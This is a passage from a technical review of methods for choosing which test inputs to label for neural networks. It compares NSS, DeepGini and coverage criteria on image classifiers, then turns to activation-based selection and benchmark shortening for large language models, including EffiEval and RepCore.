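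The transformation used to find the sensitive neurons had less effect. When Huang and colleagues varied only that transformation, the FDR at a 5% budget ranged from 69.8% to 76.0% for ResNet-20 and from 61.8% to 75.9% for VGG-16.

Huang and colleagues recommend mixing all seven transformations because a team cannot know in advance which is best. But a small labelled sample might be enough to identify it. In a random sample of 300 images from the ResNet-20 pool, the 60 that NSS ranked highest would contain about 46 faults with blur and 21 with contrast, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

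### The 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues compared their method, DuFP, with 23 existing methods, including NSS. Four of the 23 use coverage, six use surprise, and six use output uncertainty, two of them with adjustments from hidden layers. The other seven, including NSS and PRIMA, look for particular signs of failure. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and used networks that other researchers had trained.

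The clean pools were the ordinary test sets. The corrupted pools contained images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions, and texts with added typing errors, autocorrect errors or poorly chosen synonyms. In the attacked half of each adversarial pool, each image received one of five attacks, chosen at random, and each text received one of two, also chosen at random.

The table gives the APFD in percent for the clean, corrupted and adversarial pools, in that order.

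| Dataset, network | Accuracy | NSS | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 57.0 / 52.0 / 59.2 | 83.7 / 54.8 / 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 80.3 | 53.4 / 53.5 / 54.4 | 77.2 / 70.1 / 49.6 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95.4 | 54.1 / 55.3 / 56.6 | 88.7 / 87.8 / 50.3 |
| ImageNet-100, DeiT | 88.8 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 69.1 | 86.9 / 86.0 / 84.3 |

On clean images, NSS was only slightly better than random order on the three convolutional networks, and it trailed DeepGini by 24 to 35 points. It did better on DeiT but still trailed DeepGini by almost 20 points. The improvement may be unrelated to the transformer architecture, because DeiT was tested on ImageNet-100, which also has larger images and ten times as many classes.

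NSS beat DeepGini by 5 to 8 points on the adversarial pools of the convolutional networks. This may be because a slight rotation or blur can undo an attack, which would change neuron activations unusually strongly. But NSS scored only 4 to 9 points above random order, and simply counting activated neurons (NAC with CTM) did better on all three pools.

Weiss and Tonella had left adversarial images out of their experiments because they expected such images to favour output-based scores. Many attacks stop changing an image once a wrong class is slightly more probable than the others. The probabilities are then close together, which makes the error easy for DeepGini to find. In the re-test, DeepGini still worked well on the adversarial pools of the transformers but not on those of the convolutional networks. Whether an adversarial pool favours DeepGini evidently depends on the network and probably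 also on the attacks.

Li and colleagues did not run NSS on their two BERT models and do not explain why. The seven transformations, which include rotation and blurring, apply only to images. A version for text would need other small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms.

Both teams tested their own methods. NSS won most comparisons in the study that introduced it, and DuFP beat NSS in all 12 pools in the study that introduced DuFP.

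### What could explain the difference

The published APFD figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report an APFD of 99.9% for NSS, while Li and colleagues measured 53.4%. The 2024 figures cannot be ordinary APFDs for the pools described in the paper.

For LeNet-1 on MNIST, the reported APFD is 99.2%. Faults make up 21.3% of the test pool, so a perfect ranking would score 1 − 0.213/2, or 89.4%. The reported score is possible only if Huang and colleagues rescaled APFD so that a perfect ranking gets 100%.

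Rescaling alone does not solve the problem, because the reported FDRs imply a lower limit. A pool of 10,000 images contains 2,130 faults. According to the FDRs, NSS had found this many after each budget:

| Images labelled | Faults found |
|---|---|
| 500 | 409 |
| 1,000 | 706 |
| 1,500 | 875 |
| 2,000 | 1,066 |

The best ranking that fits the FDRs would put the faults first within each batch of 500 images, and the remaining 1,064 faults immediately after the first 2,000 images. Its APFD would be 83.8%. Rescaling raises this to 92.9%, still well below 99.2%.

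The APFD scores may therefore come from different pools with far fewer faults. The scores for random order also suggest this, because they range from 47.1% to 53.3%, but with 2,000 or more faults they should stay within about one point of 50%.

The FDRs allow a fairer comparison. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they imply an APFD between about 59% and 79%, assuming the ranking did no worse than random after the first 20% of the pool. That is still higher than the 53.4% in the re-test, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The order of the methods still differs, with NSS clearly beating DeepGini in one study and clearly losing to it in the other.

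Under-training probably explains little of this. Li and colleagues' ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was less accurate than the one in the 2024 study (80.3% compared with 86.1%), and NSS still did badly. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of under-training, because a network that stopped training early may be less confident in its errors than an equally accurate one that trained for longer.

The altered pool is a stronger candidate. Huang and colleagues used the same seven transformations to create the pool and compute NSS. These transformations nearly doubled the number of faults, which means that many of the faults were images the network misclassified because they had been rotated, blurred or shifted. If rotating a particular shoe image easily causes a misclassification, rotating it again may change the neurons' activations a lot. NSS would then be good at finding the kind of errors the experimenters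 had created, but not the errors in an ordinary test set.

The corrupted pools partly test this idea. Li and colleagues took their corrupted Fashion-MNIST images from Weiss and Tonella, whose alterations included blur, brightness changes and rotation. NSS scored only 52.0 there, so some overlap between the alterations and the transformations was not enough to make it work. However, the test is inconclusive because DeepGini scored only 54.8 on that pool and no method exceeded 59.

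The implementation could also account for a large part of the difference. Li and colleagues took most of the rival programs from their official repositories and rewrote the others from the papers, but they do not say which they did with NSS. The choice of layer alone could make NSS fail. When Huang and colleagues used the first encoder layer of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, NSS had an FDR of 30.3%, compared with 28.9% for random selection. A program that read a layer too early in the network would produce scores close to the 53.4% in the re-test.

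Running the original program with the same network on both an unaltered and an altered pool would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, the 2024 results mainly support using NSS on images altered in the same ways as those tested. A team with ordinary images has more reason to trust DeepGini, which also did well in experiments by researchers who weren't proposing a method of their own.

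### Pools that contain misleading inputs

In *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which selection methods fail. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), gives detailed results for ten pairs of dataset and network. They did not test NSS, but they did test DSA, which also reads hidden layers.

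The table gives test-relative coverage on unaltered images with a budget of 10%. Traffic-Sign contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset, network | Random | DSA | PRIMA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
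| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Traffic-Sign, LeNet-5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Traffic-Sign, VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

DeepGini beat DSA on eight of the ten networks and trailed it by 0.01 on the other two. DeepGini and softmax were both among the best three of the nine methods, including random selection, on every network. DeepGini's advantage is therefore fairly consistent across four families of convolutional network, although all the datasets consist of images.

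Hu and colleagues then generated two kinds of misleading image by repeatedly changing the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of ordinary test images and keeping the versions that came closest to the goal. For the first kind, the goal was a correct classification with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network had to give the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, with the runner-up within 0.01 of it. For the second kind, the goal was a wrong classification with a probability above 0.95. They added as many of these images to the pool as there were labels in the budget.

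| Method | Coverage, original pool | Coverage with doubtful correct images added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Softmax | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The doubtful images filled most of the top places in DeepGini's list, so it did no better than random selection. This is a worst case, since an ordinary pool would rarely contain enough such images to use up the budget. PRIMA was less affected. Hu and colleagues suggest that the predictions for these images often stay the same when PRIMA alters the images, even though they are close to the decision boundary. NSS also selects for instability, so it might share this advantage, but nobody seems to have tested it on such images.

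DeepGini found none of the confident errors, which confirms its main weakness. Its overall coverage fell from 0.69 to 0.45. On MNIST with LeNet-1, coverage fell only because the number of faults had grown. DeepGini found about 180 ordinary faults both before and after the confident errors were added, but the divisor rose from 193, the number of faults in the original pool, to 1,000, the budget.

DSA's result is more surprising because a method that uses the hidden layers is supposed to help with confident errors. It found no more of them than random selection did, and its overall coverage also dropped to the random level. Sorting by DSA could not have produced that drop. In the CIFAR-10 pool for ResNet-20, DSA had found 420 faults with 1,000 labels. Only about 90 of the added images entered the selection, and all of them were faults, so even if each displaced an ordinary fault, coverage should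 have stayed at 0.42 or above. Hu and colleagues report 0.12.

Unlike its DSA, an input's rank by surprise coverage depends on the rest of the pool. The drop may therefore be another result of that kind of ranking, and it is weak evidence about whether hidden layers can reveal confident errors.

Misleading images also made retraining less useful. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, retraining on inputs from the unaltered pool raised accuracy by 3.6 points with DeepGini, 1.5 with DSA and 0.8 with random selection. When the pool contained doubtful correct images, 55 of 80 networks were less accurate after retraining.

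Hu and colleagues tested two methods that use hidden layers to estimate a network's accuracy and found that, like NSS, they are sensitive to the choice of layer. The methods beat random selection only with hand-picked layers, even though the only candidates were the last three hidden layers.

A newer benchmark, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of data, comparing 15 methods on 13 networks that process images, film reviews or Android apps. The methods include DeepGini, neuron coverage, LSA and DSA, but not NSS. For fault detection, the results were largely stable across budgets, and the best methods tended to be slower. The researchers saw no clear change in performance between types of altered data, whereas in Li and colleagues' study, DeepGini's scores fell sharply on the adversarial pools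 of the convolutional networks. Of the 26 earlier papers on test selection that Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 used images, two used text and one used Android apps.

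## Activation-based selection for large language models

A classifier outputs one set of class probabilities per input, but a large language model generates its answer one token at a time. A selection method for a language model can therefore use activations from the question, the answer or both.

Faults are also harder to define. A maths problem has one correct answer, so a program can still mark each attempt right or wrong. But a sentence can have many good translations. Ren and colleagues score translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. Because BLEU is a graded score, a team would need to choose a cut-off for faults before it could calculate an FDR or APFD. In safety tests, a harmful answer may count as a fault even if it is accurate.

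DeepGini has no obvious equivalent for whole answers, because a language model gives probabilities for the next token. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", the first token gets a DeepGini score of 0.50, even though both answers mean the same thing.

Large language models also have far more neurons. Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has about 745,000 neurons by the definition that Ren and colleagues use, nearly 12 times as many as BERT. The memory needed for criteria that compare pairs of neurons grows even faster. Covariance matrices for all the layers of this model would take up about 22 GB.

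Criteria that need each neuron's normal range are also hard to apply, because that range is measured over the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, ruled out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because processing all the training data would take too long. The hidden states for 8,000 queries alone took up 5.2 TB. A program could store only each neuron's minimum and maximum, but it would still have to run the model on all the training data.

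### Combining activations over tokens

Researchers handle multiple tokens in different ways. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over the input, while Zhou and colleagues mainly use the last token of the query. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron as activated if it passes a threshold at any token of the answer. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's final layer at the last token of the answer.

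Whether a neuron counts as activated can depend on the rule. For example, a neuron might output 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 on the three tokens of a question, then 0.4, 2.0 and 0.1 on the three tokens of the answer.

| Rule | Value | Activated at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the question | 0.4 | no |
| Last token of the question | 0.9 | yes |
| Highest value in the answer | 2.0 | yes |
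| Last token of the answer | 0.1 | no |

The last token of a query is a natural place to measure coverage because it is the only query token whose activations can reflect the whole query. Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage at the tokens of the answer. In the three larger of their four models, the difference in coverage between harmful queries and paraphrases of ordinary ones shrank as the answer got longer. Stopping at the query also takes less computation because the model does not have to generate an answer.

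### Errors, variety and balance

Ren and colleagues examined whether coverage reveals errors, variety and class balance in a set of texts. Their models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion, and included BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification: news topics, film reviews, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another.

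The study tested NAC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC along with three newer criteria. Neural coverage (NLC) adds up the covariances between neurons in each layer, and NLC+ ignores inputs that would lower the total. Causality-aware coverage (CC) is the share of neuron-to-neuron connections whose effect the tests reveal.

To test for errors, they started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added 5,000 slightly altered copies. In one version the alterations left the predictions unchanged, and in the other they caused errors. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question had no effect, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led to a wrong answer. The table gives the rise in coverage in percentage points, first for the harmless alterations and then for those that caused errors.

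| Criterion | Decoder-only (such as LLaMA) | Encoder-only (such as BERT) | Encoder-decoder (T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues found that errors had an average advantage of only 0.32% over harmless alterations in raising coverage. Coverage rose mainly because the set contained more texts. Though small, the difference between errors and harmless alterations was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to rise. NAC on decoder-only models is a partial exception, since errors raised it more than twice as much as harmless alterations did.

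Chance can explain most of the large NBC increases. The original 5,000 texts already crossed 49.6% of the range limits in BERT and 49.7% in T5. Coverage of about half is expected if the ranges came from another 5,000 similar texts, because a neuron's highest activation is then equally likely to occur in either set. Adding 5,000 more ordinary texts would raise the expected coverage to two-thirds. Adding the error texts raised the actual coverage to between 62% and 70%.

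Coverage was much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared coverage for 5,000 different texts, 5,000 near-copies of a small subset, and a larger set of near-copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller set of near-copies. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

The expected order partly depends on size, because it requires a larger set of near-copies to have higher coverage than a smaller one. Between the two sets of 5,000 texts, the varied set had higher coverage in 52 of the 55 cases. With SNAC on BERT, for example, coverage was 49.8% for the varied texts and 32.4% for the near-copies. The other three cases were ties in which NAC was at or near 100%.

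A test of class balance compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Coverage can therefore reveal a missing class, but the experiment did not test whether it can distinguish an even split from, say, 90% and 10%.

The results were similar for BERT, T5 and LLaMA, although none of these models has more than 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied set of texts to label, but they did not test this.

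They used coverage to guide the generation of new texts, keeping an altered text and altering it further if it raised coverage. Random alteration produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 classification texts. Guiding the alteration by NAC alone produced 1,604 errors, and guiding it by NAC, NBC and SNAC together produced 2,045. Using all three took about 265 seconds (0.03 seconds per text) for classification and 7,702 seconds (0.77 seconds per text) for translation and summarisation.

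### Harmful queries

Texts with a few altered letters remain close to the originals. Zhou and colleagues compared more distinct kinds of query in four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. Adding 500 paraphrases to 1,500 ordinary queries raised NAC in the attention layers by an average of 3.2% of its original value, while adding 500 harmful queries instead raised it by 15.2%.

They used this difference to decide which queries to test first. A query gets priority if it raises coverage by more than the average paraphrase does. On a mix of 500 paraphrases and 500 harmful queries, this rule classified 84.6% of the queries correctly with OPT-125M, 90.6% with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 83.6% with Pythia-12B.

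A harmful query counted as a correct choice regardless of how the model answered. The accuracy therefore measures how well coverage separates two kinds of query, not how many failures a tester would find. The rule may still help remove near-duplicates from a large pool.

### How EffiEval shortens a benchmark

If coverage reflects variety better than it reflects errors, it may be more suitable for choosing a representative sample. EffiEval applies it to benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Because no labeling is needed, the main expense can be running every model on every question. EffiEval therefore aims to find a small subset that ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark.

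EffiEval runs one model, the selector, on all the questions. For each token of an answer, it calculates how much every feed-forward neuron contributes to that token's score:

contribution = activation × effect of one unit of activation on the token's score

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the score of the token "12" by 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that score. This calculation applies the neuron's output directly to the final token scores, so it leaves out any processing in later layers.

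A neuron counts as activated if its contribution passes a threshold at any token of the answer. The threshold depends on the layer and lets through roughly the top 0.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main selector, each layer has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so a question activates about 14 per layer, or roughly 450 of 459,000 in all. Wang and colleagues treat these neurons as capabilities, which is a loose use of the word because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

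The method then builds the subset as CAM does, always adding the question that activates the most new neurons. This greedy approach reaches at least 63% of the highest coverage possible with k questions. At each step, adding all k questions of the best subset would close the gap to that maximum, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the maximum, which is below 1/e, or about 37%.

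Because each question activates so few neurons, coverage saturates more slowly than it did in LeNet. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, EffiEval needed 2,082 questions to cover 80% of the neurons that the full set activates. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, it needed only 125 of 10,042 questions.

### How well the ranking survives

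Wang and colleagues compared rankings of 17 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The next table gives τ for subsets of 100 questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and ARC contains science questions. tinyBenchmarks is a published selection of questions based on earlier models' scores.

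| Selection | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| Clusters of similar questions | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.915 | 0.865 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.796 | 0.851 | 0.912 | 0.878 |
| EffiEval | 0.959 | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.891 |

The 17 models form 136 pairs. On GSM8K, EffiEval put about 3 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9 for a random subset. On MMLU, the numbers were 7 and 10.

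Except on GSM8K, EffiEval's leads could easily be luck. The τ of random subsets had a standard deviation of 3.6 to 4.8 points, more than EffiEval's lead on the other three benchmarks. EffiEval's results varied less over five runs, but on GSM8K, ARC and MMLU this was partly because the runs selected many of the same questions.

In a separate comparison, metabench, another method that selects inputs using earlier models' scores, did better than EffiEval on ARC (0.937 to 0.878) and MMLU (0.933 to 0.885), but EffiEval did better on the other two benchmarks.

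With larger subsets, even random selection works well. For 2,082 MMLU questions, τ was 0.968 with random selection, 0.980 with clusters and 0.985 with EffiEval. The clusters came from a separate text-embedding model, so most of EffiEval's advantage over random selection may come from spreading the questions over many topics, which a team can do without access to a model's neurons.

The saving grows with the number of models. If all 17 models answer all of MMLU, they produce about 239,000 answers. If the selector answers every question and the other 16 models answer only the 2,082 selected ones, the total falls to about 47,000.

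### Using one model's selection for other models

EffiEval uses one model's neurons to choose questions for all the others. NSS and DeepGini were also tested on many networks, but with a new selection for each one. A method could work well when it selects inputs separately for each network and still produce selections that are useless for other networks.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the selector matters by replacing Llama-3.1-8B with two Qwen models while keeping the number of questions the same. The table gives τ.

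| Selector | GSM8K, 446 questions | ARC, 332 | HellaSwag, 125 | MMLU, 2,082 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.911 | 0.968 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.867 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.912 |

The selections beat random choice in 9 of 12 cases, so questions chosen with one model can often be used to test others, including those from other companies. But the failures are large. On MMLU, the 2,082 questions chosen with Qwen2.5 ranked the models no better than the 100 chosen with Llama. Scores on the Qwen2.5 selection also differed from the full-benchmark scores by an average of 10.9 points, compared with 0.9 for random questions. Wang and colleagues explain that some of the questions were too easy to separate the models.

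Selecting HellaSwag questions with Llama worked worse than random selection because Llama refused to answer some questions. Wang and colleagues therefore used Qwen2.5 for their main HellaSwag results. A team with a new benchmark would not know which model to select questions with unless it had already run several models on all the questions, which is what it wants to avoid.

An independent test was less favourable to EffiEval. Zhang and colleagues used subsets of 10 to 50 questions from five benchmarks, with more than 90 models on most benchmarks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.77 for EffiEval and 0.82 for random selection. EffiEval did better than random selection on two benchmarks but much worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where its correlation was 0.63 compared with 0.82 for random selection.

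Even on GSM8K, where EffiEval had its clearest success, it scored 0.88 with 50 questions, while random selection scored 0.92. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity between activations does not carry over reliably from one model family to another. Their use of smaller subsets may also have contributed to this result, and they were introducing a competing method.

### RepCore and the cost of recording activations

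That method, RepCore, uses ten source models instead of one. It works in four steps:

1. Run the source models on the full benchmark, mark their answers, and save each model's final hidden state at the last token of every answer.
2. Train a small network to compress each hidden state to 32 numbers from which it can predict whether the answer is correct.
3. Average these numbers over the ten models, group similar questions, and choose the most central question in each group.
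4. Run a new model on the chosen questions and estimate its full score by regression.

For subsets of 10 to 50 questions, RepCore's rank correlation averaged 0.84, which was 0.02 higher than random selection. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hidden states were responsible for this gain. With 30 questions, grouping them by the source models' right and wrong answers gave 0.850, about the same as random selection, while grouping by hidden states gave 0.868. The advantage nearly disappeared with 200 questions, where RepCore reached 0.975 and random selection reached 0.972.

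The choice of source models also mattered. With 30 questions, the correlation was 0.848 for sources from the Qwen and Ovis families and 0.686 for sources from the Llama and InternVL families. When Zhang and colleagues drew the sources from the 30 oldest models and tested newer ones, RepCore's lead over random selection fell to less than one point (0.853 versus 0.845).

Recording the hidden states added little time. A source model took an average of 9,893 seconds to complete a benchmark with recording and 9,853 seconds without it, a difference of 0.4%. The later steps took 480 seconds. The saved states took up between 0.11 and 1.25 GB, or about 10 KB per question and model on the largest benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues needed about 650 MB per query. Running ten models on every question takes much longer than the other steps, about 27 hours if they run one after another.

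Hidden states are most useful when few earlier results exist. With five source models and 30 questions, RepCore scored 0.860 and AnchorPoints, which uses only right and wrong answers, scored 0.640. With 20 source models, RepCore scored 0.864 and AnchorPoints 0.861. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) also uses only earlier models' scores. Its method chooses questions that are informative but not redundant, and predicts more accurately than existing methods except with very little data.

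### Choosing prompts to label

Benchmark questions already have answers, so these experiments do not show which unlabelled prompts a team should check first. EffiEval's neuron counts do not seem to help with that choice. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between questions the selector answered correctly and ones it got wrong. They consider this an advantage because it keeps the selection independent of performance, but someone looking for faults needs a score that depends on performance. The test used only ten samples per group, so it could have missed a small difference.

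Other patterns in the activations may be more informative. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) examines how the set of activated neurons relates to a model's performance and uses the results to combine several answers to the same question. *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) is closer to test selection because it chooses unlabelled examples for people to label. It scores the examples by counting activated neurons and groups them by how much their sets of activated neurons overlap. But it uses the labelled examples as demonstrations in a prompt, not as tests.

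A smaller model's predictions may be enough to choose which tests to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to help choose which texts to label for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On four classification tasks, a small number of labels gave accurate estimates of the larger model's average loss. The method estimates overall performance rather than trying to find as many faults as possible, but it needs no access to either model's neurons.
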